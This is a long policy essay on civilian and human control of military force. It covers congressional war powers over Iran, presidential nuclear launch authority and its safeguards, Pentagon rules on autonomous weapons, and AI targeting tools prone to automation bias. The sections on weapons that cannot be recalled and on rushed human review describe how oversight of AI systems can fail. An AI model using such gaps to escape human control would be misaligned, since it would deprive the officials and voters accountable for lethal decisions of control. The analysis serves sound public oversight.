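Democrats want to attach a condition to the temporary funding the government needs after 11 December. A draft by Senators Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine would bar the use of funds for force against Iran until Congress authorises it, in return for billions of dollars to replenish weapons stocks. The aim, according to *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026), is to stop new money from paying for offensive operations while leaving the administration free to act defensively. Senate Republican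 leader John Thune said he would like to think a compromise was possible. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that there was still no agreement on 1 December.

A spending ban would be harder to ignore than a concurrent resolution because it would be law, and officials who spend money against the law take a personal risk. But the effect of this ban would depend on the meaning of "defensive". When a reporter asked in April whether the blockade was an act of war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "a defensive measure". A ban limited to new money would also let the administration use older funds, as it did to pay troops in 2025. If the two sides fail to agree, the government shuts down, but Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, pointed out that a shutdown would not end the war.

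### Speed, secrecy and consent

After Trump's first strikes on Iran, in June 2025, Republican senator Bill Hagerty said that Congress must not "shackle our president in the middle of a crisis". Kaine replied that the country should not send its sons and daughters to war without a political consensus. Both remarks appear in ABC News' *Senate rejects effort to restrain Trump on Iran*.

Hagerty's argument is convincing when missiles are already on their way, and Germany's law, Britain's convention and the American resolution all allow for such cases. The argument is much weaker for a campaign that a government has prepared for weeks, and it offers no reason for a president not to ask for approval in the third month of a war.

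Secrecy is a better reason to avoid a vote before a single surprise raid, since a public debate would warn the target. A legislature can reduce the problem by having a few members briefed in private, but those members cannot then explain their objections to voters. After the raid, the target knows about the attack, so secrecy is no longer a reason to delay a vote.

Supporters of a vote also say it gives a war more legitimacy and more lasting support. Members who have voted for a mission find it harder to disown later, and soldiers know that their country's representatives chose to send them. A government that has to publish its aims may also notice that they are inconsistent. But legislators can consent to a bad war, as Congress did in 2002 and the Commons did in 2003, when they approved the invasion of Iraq on the basis of false intelligence.

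Researchers disagree about whether parliamentary vetoes reduce the use of force. Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall found that European countries whose parliaments had strong war powers tended to contribute less to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In a 2018 study, Wolfgang Wagner also looked at Kosovo, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State, and found no general effect. Iraq may have been unusual because the public in many countries strongly opposed the war. A parliamentary veto makes little difference when most parties support a mission.

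A veto can matter in a single case. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament voted by 264 to 250 to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, but the motion needed a majority of everyone present, and with 19 abstentions it fell three votes short. The United States had to invade without a northern front. Vote statistics leave out missions that governments never propose because they expect to lose, and nobody can count those missions directly, so the German record of approvals could hide a good deal of restraint.

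### One person's order

None of these procedures limits an American president who decides to use nuclear weapons. On 10 August 1945 Harry Truman ordered that nobody was to drop a third atomic bomb without his express approval, and the decision has belonged to the president alone ever since. No law requires him to consult anyone, and neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a veto. He would normally speak to his military advisers and then identify himself with a code he carries. Officers check that the order comes from him and pass it to the crews.

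The usual justification is that a president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch before an attack destroyed some American missiles. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner. That argument applies only when an attack is under way. A president considering using nuclear weapons first, in a war that had gone on for weeks, would have time to seek approval.

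Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have for years proposed barring a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2018 that the defence secretary should certify that an order to strike first was genuine and the attorney general should certify that it was lawful. Opponents reply that allies and enemies might doubt American threats if several people had to agree. Congress has adopted neither proposal.

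The only legal check on a nuclear launch below the president is the duty to refuse a criminal order. In November 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that officers would not carry out an illegal launch order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. The crews who turn the keys are in a worse position to judge whether an order is legal. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could be sure that an order came from a sane president. The air force took him out of training and eventually discharged him.

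Senior officials have occasionally tried to add a check of their own. James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, reportedly told commanders in 1974 to consult him before acting on unusual orders from the president. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reminded the officers who handle launch orders that the procedures included him. He later testified that he was only making sure everyone followed the rules. An officer who stopped a lawful order because he distrusted the president would be making a decision that voters had given to the president, though many people may be glad of such a check.

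### Always and never

Nuclear weapons have to work every time the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because most ways of meeting one requirement make the other harder to meet.

Requiring two officers to act together to launch can reduce the risk of an unauthorised launch but increase the risk that a genuine order is not carried out. If, as an illustration, one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders and one in 50 would fail to act on a genuine order, requiring two officers instead of one would cut the chance of an unauthorised launch to one in a million. It would also raise the chance of a failed launch from 2 per cent to almost 4 per cent, because either officer's failure is enough to stop the launch. These figures assume that the two decide independently, which is doubtful for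 people who have the same training and see the same screens.

Feaver distinguished two ways of controlling nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, civilians keep the ability to launch to themselves, for example by holding codes that the crews lack. Under delegative control, they give officers the weapons and the means to use them, and rely on orders and discipline to prevent misuse. Assertive control protects better against a rogue commander, but it leaves a country more vulnerable to an enemy who kills its leaders or cuts their communications before they can order a launch.

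The United States began with assertive control. A 1946 law gave custody of the bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, so the military would have had to ask for them. As the Soviet Union built its own bombs and warning times shrank, the armed forces said they could not wait, and by the early 1960s they held most of the stockpile.

Eisenhower went further and authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation. Under instructions from the late 1950s, they could do so if the country or its forces came under attack and there was no time to reach the president. Killing the president would therefore not prevent retaliation, but a commander who had lost contact with Washington might have to decide alone whether a nuclear war had started. Kennedy's advisers warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate could start a nuclear war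 on his own initiative, but he kept the arrangement. Lyndon Johnson narrowed it in 1968. The government has not disclosed what instructions apply today.

Britain instead delegates through a sealed letter that each new prime minister writes to the commanders of its nuclear submarines. They open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. In it, the prime minister may tell them to retaliate, hold fire, use their own judgement or put themselves under an ally's command. As far as the public knows, the crews need no code from London to fire. Britain trusts its naval officers with this, and few people there worry about a coup. The same arrangement would be much riskier for a government that feared its own officers.

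### What a lock can do

In December 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a single young American sentry. Scientists proposed a device, which the military calls a permissive action link, that would keep a weapon from working until someone entered the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks installed on the American weapons in Europe, and they later spread to most of the arsenal.

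Many officers disliked the locks because a weapon would be useless if its code failed to arrive. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the air force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The air force denies this. If Blair was right, officers had effectively disabled a civilian safeguard without the knowledge of the civilians responsible for it.

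Locks on nuclear weapons are most useful when an army or an ally is unreliable. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the power to Incirlik air base, where the United States reportedly kept several dozen nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. If plotters had seized one of those bombs, its lock would have kept them from simply setting it off.

But a lock responds only to the code. It cannot tell why someone has entered it.

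| Situation | What the lock does |
|---|---|
| A rebel officer seizes a weapon but has no code | Prevents its use |
| The president lawfully orders retaliation | Allows it |
| The president believes a false warning of attack | Allows the launch |
| The president orders an obviously criminal attack | Allows it |
| An attack kills everyone who could release the code | Prevents even lawful retaliation |

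The third and fourth rows describe failures of judgement, which a better lock would not correct. Preventing them takes another person with the information to recognise a mistake or a crime, and the authority and time to refuse. The lock keeps officers from usurping the president's authority, but the country has little protection if the president misuses it.

### Keeping the decision from a machine

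A government could also give the launch decision to a computer. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders to its missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, Perimeter's designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to officers in a bunker.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence authorization bill for 2027 would prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban follows a bipartisan bill introduced in 2023 and comes with wider rules on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A defence law of December 2024 already states, as policy, that AI should not weaken the principle that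 people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but a later administration could interpret that statement loosely.

The ban is not yet law. The full Senate has not passed the committee's bill, and at the end of November the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The joint text must include the ban, both chambers must pass it, and Trump must sign it.

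Some strategists have argued that an automatic system would deter a surprise attack, because killing the president would not prevent retaliation. The United States needs such a system less than most countries do, since its submarines at sea would survive an attack. An automatic system could also launch missiles in response to a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it unlikely that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

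The Senate's ban would cover only the decision to launch. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting, so software could still help detect an attack or choose targets for retaliation. If the software detected an attack that was not happening, a president with ten minutes to decide might have little other information, and his order would still legally count as a human decision.

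## Autonomous weapons: who authorises what a machine may attack

Only a president can order an American nuclear strike, but an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without anyone approving each attack. American warships have carried one such weapon since 1980, the Phalanx, a gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would have no time to judge each one. Newer weapons can search a wide area for hours. People still decide what these weapons may attack, but they decide earlier, when they define the targets, test the software and choose where and for how long the weapons will operate.

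### One drone and the people behind it

Suppose the US Army wants an armed drone to patrol a border valley and destroy enemy tanks. The enemy jams radio signals, so the drone has to be able to attack without contacting its operator. Under current American policy, these people would make the main decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to fight, and within what limits | The president and Congress | The purpose and scope of the war |
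| What the software will recognise as a tank | The army's programme office and its contractor, under the army secretary | The design and its known weaknesses |
| Whether to develop the drone, and later whether to field it | Three senior Pentagon officials at each stage | Whether people can exercise enough judgment over its use |
| Whether the tests are good enough | Army testers and, for major programmes, the Pentagon's operational testing office | The evidence that the drone works |
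| Where and for how long it may hunt | The regional commander and subordinate officers | The risk to everyone in the valley |
| Whether to launch it now | The captain in charge of the drone | What a careful officer would know at that moment |

A captain launches an autonomous drone at 2 p.m. for a six-hour patrol. At 4 p.m. the president agrees to a ceasefire, but jamming blocks the signal recalling the drone. An hour later the drone finds a tank driving home and destroys it.

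Nobody disobeyed an order, and the drone stayed within every limit its users had set. The captain had no reason to expect a ceasefire. The commander who allowed six-hour patrols under jamming bears more responsibility, as do the officials who approved a drone that its users might be unable to recall. The length of a patrol affects how quickly an elected leader can stop a war. A one-hour limit would have prevented this attack, though the army would have needed six times as many launches to cover the same period.

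The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be unfair to blame anyone for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon, because neither its programmer nor its commander controls what it does. In the valley, it is possible to blame particular people for particular decisions, but the captain can point to the commander's time limit, and the commander can point to the officials who approved the drone.

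### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out the American rules. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each target. A captain who understands a drone, knows the valley where it will operate and chooses when to launch it may be exercising enough judgment.

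The directive does not explain what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the reference to human judgment but called the new text a missed opportunity to clear up the old one's ambiguities. American diplomats have reasonably argued that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. There is less time to deliberate when a ship's gun must stop an incoming missile than when a weapon is hunting tanks near a village. But without a minimum, it is hard to show that any particular weapon violates the standard.

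The directive is more precise about who must approve a weapon. Before the army begins formal development of its drone, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the army fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Two of the three reviewers at each stage, the under secretaries, are civilians, and any one reviewer can stop the weapon.

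Before development, the reviewers check that the drone's design will keep attacks within the area and time its commander intends. If the drone cannot stay within that area and time, it must break off the attack or ask an operator before continuing. The reviewers also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether there are plans for realistic tests. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the finished drone meets these requirements, that its operators understand its limits, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

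The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so the reviewers do not have to be sure that the drone will never attack the wrong target. The directive gives no number, so they have to judge how many mistakes are tolerable.

### Exemptions and waivers

Small differences in what a weapon is meant to do determine whether it needs this senior review.

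| What the weapon is meant to do | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the six tanks that an operator has picked out on a bridge | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Destroy any tank of a certain model in the valley | Autonomous | Yes |
| Do the same while an operator watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down missiles attacking a staffed base, under an operator's supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous, for local defence | No |
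| Jam the electronics of enemy equipment without destroying it | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor physically destructive | No |

The first two rows depend on the directive's definition of a "specific target group". Six particular tanks count as such a group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that can work both ways needs the review, even if its users expect that they will usually pick the targets themselves.

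The defensive exemption covers only supervised attacks on equipment, not people. It also covers defending drones and uncrewed ships. Exempt weapons must still pass ordinary tests and legal reviews.

The army itself first judges whether its drone needs the senior review. A Pentagon working group can advise, but only if asked. After an update, the army must also judge whether the new software, targets or surroundings differ "substantially" from what the reviewers approved. A programme office behind schedule has an obvious reason to find no substantial difference.

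The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the reviewing officials. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the requirement that three senior officials approve the weapon, but the standard of human judgment and the separate duty to check that the weapon is legal still apply.

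The directive also leaves out cyber weapons and mines, and it binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border agencies. The Pentagon can sell autonomous weapons to other governments under its normal export procedures, but Human Rights Watch warns that the United States would then lose exclusive control over them.

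### A policy the Pentagon can rewrite

Directive 3000.09 is a Department of Defense policy, not a law, and Congress did not vote on any version of it. The department amended *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in 2017, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks later approved the current version, which cancelled it.

So far the changes to the directive have been modest. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the sentence on human judgment had stayed the same, and thought that changing it would have been very significant because American diplomats had relied on it at the United Nations. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the 2023 version "a clarification, not a major change". Hicks kept the sentence, but a future deputy secretary could remove it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and, since 2024, to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves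 and deploys. To block a change, Congress would have to pass another law.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days, until 3 September, and required it to review the text every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, though it may have written one without announcing it.

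Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to rapid adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of giving only lip service to civil liberties. The memorandum does call for AI that people can monitor and correct, and for commanders to remain accountable. But it mentions neither the standard of human judgment nor the senior review, so the Pentagon could weaken both and still comply.

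There are also technical reasons to revise the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for updated definitions because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. For example, if the patrol drone's software finds ten vehicles and an operator approves all ten in two seconds, the drone is formally semi-autonomous and exempt from the review, although the operator has hardly chosen anything.

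### The Senate's proposed law

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of this policy into law in June 2026, in its defence authorization bill for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's bill would write the existing review process into law and require weapons with autonomous functions to:

- allow human operators to supervise them and give those operators enough information to do so
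- include ways to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation accident investigators have long relied on such records. If the patrol drone nearly attacked a tractor in one valley, a captain in another could learn of it from the repository before the drone attacked one there. A requirement to keep target records would also help investigators tell a bad order from a software fault, provided the records survive. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would have to transmit its data first, which jamming might prevent.

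Jamming also complicates supervision. An operator who has lost contact cannot stop an attack, so a strict reading of the bill might rule out the patrol drone. The Pentagon could argue that automatic shutdown after an hour without contact satisfies the requirement. The result would depend heavily on how officials, and perhaps courts, interpreted words such as "supervision".

The bill would not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. Most of the text came from the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomes the senators' efforts but argues that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians.

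None of these provisions is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a Senate vote to begin considering the bill failed in July, with 50 votes in favour, 46 against and 60 needed. Negotiators had not finished a joint text with the House by the end of November, Defense Daily reports, so they had not settled which autonomous weapons rules would survive. A separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would also have to pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the authorization bill expires then, Reed is in line to lead the committee that writes the next one.

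### Who checks the tests

Whether an approval is sound depends on the evidence behind it. Suppose an army flies 200 patrol drones, and each examines 50 civilian vehicles a day. If the software mistakes one in 10,000 of these vehicles for a tank, the drones will attack about one civilian vehicle a day.

Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than that. After 1,000 perfect trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30 wrongful attacks a day. Even the larger test would be a poor guide if the valley's tractors look different from those at the test range, or if the enemy has learned to disguise its tanks.

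Congress created the Pentagon's office of operational testing in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The Senate committee would require the office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered it to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size.

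Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work. The services have their own testers, and removing a repeated test saves time without much loss, but those testers belong to the organisations that want the weapons. If the Senate's proposal and the budget cut both took effect, the office would have more weapons to check and far less money to check them.

Hegseth has also shortened reviews of weapons that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order he signed on 28 September 2026. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates new risk. Officials should give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and must sign an explanation if they reject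 a request. Hegseth later issued a corrected version of the order, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

Delay can also lead to deaths. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Hegseth's order does not change the rules on when troops may fire. But some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review, so these ordinary reviews are the main check on them. An official who must explain a refusal but not an approval also has a reason to approve doubtful cases.

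### British policy and the treaty talks

Britain has no specific law on autonomous weapons either. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting limits before it starts, so the policy might also permit the patrol drone. Under a 2024 rulebook, JSP 936, the main branches of the defence establishment must appoint senior people responsible for the ethical use of AI.

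In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons and to give Parliament a central role in decisions about them. The government declined to adopt a definition, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which weapons its policy covers. But British officials are supposed to examine AI projects more closely as the risks increase, whatever the category of weapon. Applied well, that approach could lead them to scrutinise a dangerous semi-autonomous weapon that would not go through the American senior review.

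Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. Many delegations favour banning weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulating the rest. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, and Russia was among those opposed.

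No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A protocol to the convention takes effect six months after the twentieth state agrees to be bound, so even if the conference adopted one in November, it could not take effect before May 2027. If the conference failed to agree, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster bombs. This would avoid a veto, but the largest military powers might not join, as the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both those treaties.

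### Do machines keep to limits better than soldiers?

In Feaver's theory, officers shirk when their preferences differ from those of civilians and they expect to go unpunished. The patrol drone's software lacks the career interests and allies in Congress that an officer may have. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they would not act from fear, anger or revenge. If a president bans attacks beyond a river, engineers can program that boundary into every drone, whereas some soldiers might ignore it.

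This is an advantage for limits that programmers can state exactly, such as a boundary or an end time. It depends on accurate positioning, and an enemy who fakes navigation signals might lead the drone across the river. Other limits require interpretation. A soldier may recognise that a tank crew is trying to surrender even without a white flag, while the drone will detect this only if its designers anticipated the situation.

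The criteria programmed into a weapon can undermine a later human check on its use. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the soldiers accepted this, although they could have held fire. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria were very broad because the people who set them had based them on missiles available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq. It also found several other causes, including a failure of the jet's identification signal.

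Opponents can also exploit the narrow range of things a machine can recognise. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which American marines had to approach a camera that used AI to detect people. Two somersaulted towards it and two others hid under a cardboard box, and the system detected none of them. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the same tricks might not work now, but the test is still evidence that designers cannot predict everything an enemy will try.

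People can still disobey civilian leaders when a government replaces soldiers with drones. A programme office could define tanks loosely so that the drone misses fewer of them, or choose an easy test range. If civilians wanted more caution, this would be shirking in Feaver's terms, and they might find it harder to detect than a general's public defiance. Williams's *Under new management* (2026) reports that Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. The manager's office is also planning the Autonomous Warfare Command. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) notes that the manager can already influence testing priorities. An official whose success depends on fielding drones quickly has little incentive to insist on slow tests.

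Machines therefore seem likely to follow some civilian limits more exactly than soldiers do, mainly where the limits are simple and the testers foresaw the conditions. Civilians still have to supervise the people who turn a political decision into software, because a mistake in the patrol drone's software would affect all 200 drones, whereas a soldier who misunderstands an order usually makes one mistake.

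### Control of a weapon and control of the policy

Even if the captain could watch the patrol drone throughout its flight and stop any attack, he or she could not decide whether the army should have such drones, how many mistakes are acceptable, or whether to fly them over American cities. Those are policy decisions, which in a democracy belong to people whom voters can remove.

The Pentagon's recent revision of its targeting doctrine suggests how easily the public can miss such decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that officials approved the revised doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. According to the doctrine, a person currently initiates actions, but it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging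 serious moral and legal dilemmas. The doctrine is not classified, but the newest version available to the public dates from 2018.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That may accurately describe current practice, but it does not settle what the Pentagon should be allowed to do next year, which the new chapter discusses.

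Governments have good reason to keep some details secret, since an enemy who knew exactly how the patrol drone recognises a tank could disguise one. But the public can debate whether drones should hunt without supervision, and who must approve them, without seeing the software. The Pentagon has published Directive 3000.09 since 2012 without obvious harm, and publishing it allowed critics to find the exemptions and waivers.

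Autonomous weapons require both democratic control of the policy and human control of each weapon. A legislature could hold an open debate, vote for sensible limits and still see its army use a drone that nobody can recall after a ceasefire. Legislators are also too far away to notice that a particular vehicle is carrying refugees. But if everyone accepts a captain's ability to stop one attack as proof that people remain in control, officials can widen the list of permitted targets without voters or most of their representatives knowing.

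## AI systems that recommend targets: when human approval is control

Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system only recommends targets or actions, and a person formally decides. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that American forces used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, partly to flag possible targets for commanders. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions. Even if he is right, civilians may still have little control when the people who approve targets have no practical way to find the wrong ones.

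### From sensor data to a target list

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes. Much about it is secret, but a system of this kind goes through roughly these steps:

1. It gathers satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications.
2. It labels what it detects, for example as a missile launcher, often with a confidence score.
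3. It matches each detection with existing records, such as a database of known bases, and puts everything on one map.
4. It ranks the possible targets by criteria that people have set, such as how dangerous a target is and how soon it might move.
5. It suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon.
6. A person accepts the entry, rejects it or sends it back for checking.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has publicly described Maven doing much of this, including choosing the best-placed unit and proposing munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

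Once accepted, a recommended target usually goes to lawyers, weapons specialists and a commander. If they all work from the file that the software assembled, they will share its mistakes, so their reviews are not independent checks. Some of those mistakes come from outdated records rather than image recognition. Many targets are buildings that analysts identified years earlier, and a system can give a building's exact position while its record of the building's use is out of date.

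### Why rules for autonomous weapons may not apply

Directive 3000.09 requires senior review only for certain autonomous weapons. A program that shows an officer a building's coordinates would not normally need that review because it is not a weapon. A cruise missile that flies to those coordinates would not normally need it either, because it does not select its own target. This is true even if the officer approved the building after only a glance.

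The law of war still requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify what they attack, but Lyngaas reports that it sets no explicit limits on where a military may use AI in the steps leading to a strike. Legal experts warned a House of Lords inquiry about this gap in 2023. Army Technology's *Precision weapons and preventing collateral damage* quotes one of them, Noam Lubell, urging members to look at AI across "the targeting cycle," not only at autonomous weapons.

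### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose a system sends one reviewer 80 recommendations an hour and 10 per cent of them are wrong. She has 45 seconds for each. If she catches 20 per cent of the errors, she approves an average of 6.4 of the eight wrong targets each hour. At 10 recommendations an hour, she would have six minutes for each. If she then catches 80 per cent of the errors, she approves an average of one wrong target every five hours.

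Part of that improvement comes from reviewing fewer targets, including fewer real ones. To review 80 targets an hour at six minutes each, the army would need eight reviewers instead of one. Together they would approve 1.6 wrong targets an hour, a quarter of the original number.

Time helps a reviewer only if she has something to check the recommendation against. Suppose that a reviewer with enough time catches 80 per cent of errors when she has independent evidence, such as a recent image from outside the system, but only 10 per cent when she has just the system's own summary. A hurried reviewer with the independent evidence catches 20 per cent because she can study it for only one entry in four. Her superiors must also uphold her refusals, and in the last row of the table they overrule half of them.

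| Recommendations an hour | Evidence | Refusals that stand | Errors stopped | Wrong targets passed an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Independent | All | 20% | 6.4 |
| 10 | Independent | All | 80% | 0.2 |
| 10 | System's summary only | All | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | Independent | Half | 40% | 0.6 |

A reviewer who has six minutes per entry but sees only the system's summary stops a smaller share of errors than a hurried reviewer who has independent evidence.

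The error rates are invented, but the pace is realistic. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that, using Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would leave 72 seconds per decision if 20 people shared the work equally. The same year, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each man in Gaza whom a system called Lavender marked, although they believed the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army denied this account and said its analysts examined each target independently.

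### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine over one's own judgment or other evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that usually warned them of events needing a response. When the computer failed to warn them, these students responded to only 59 per cent of the events, while students with only the gauges responded to 97 per cent of the same events. Many of the students with the computer also followed its wrong advice when the gauges plainly contradicted it.

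Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested whether people defer to a robot in decisions to kill. Their two experiments, published in 2024, involved more than 500 people. Participants briefly saw a possible target, judged whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgment, and they became much less accurate.

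Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, which they were told came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The instructions described the AI system as either well tested or still in testing. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge deferred to it most, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. Task difficulty and participants' self-confidence also affected their choices.

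If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI might make them defer to it more. But Horowitz and Kahn studied the general public, before most people had much experience with chatbots, so the pattern may have changed since.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, used randomly assigned scenarios to survey officers studying at two American war colleges. The officers generally distrusted these technologies, yet supported some battlefield uses of AI more than they trusted them. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show whether these officers would catch a wrong recommendation. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, draws on earlier research to warn that deference grows under pressure and stress. Trained targeting staff may do better than students in a laboratory,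 but they also work under more pressure and stress.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children, though counts differ. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of the same compound.

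Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, although Iran has no Tomahawk missiles. By 11 March, American investigators had provisionally concluded that US forces were responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so most of what the public has heard about AI's part in the strike comes from anonymous officials, chiefly through Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarise Bloomberg's reporting.

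| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| American forces used AI tools to process targets in the war | Public statements by the military |
| The school had been visibly separate from the base for years | Commercial satellite images |
| An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the main targeting database | Anonymous officials |
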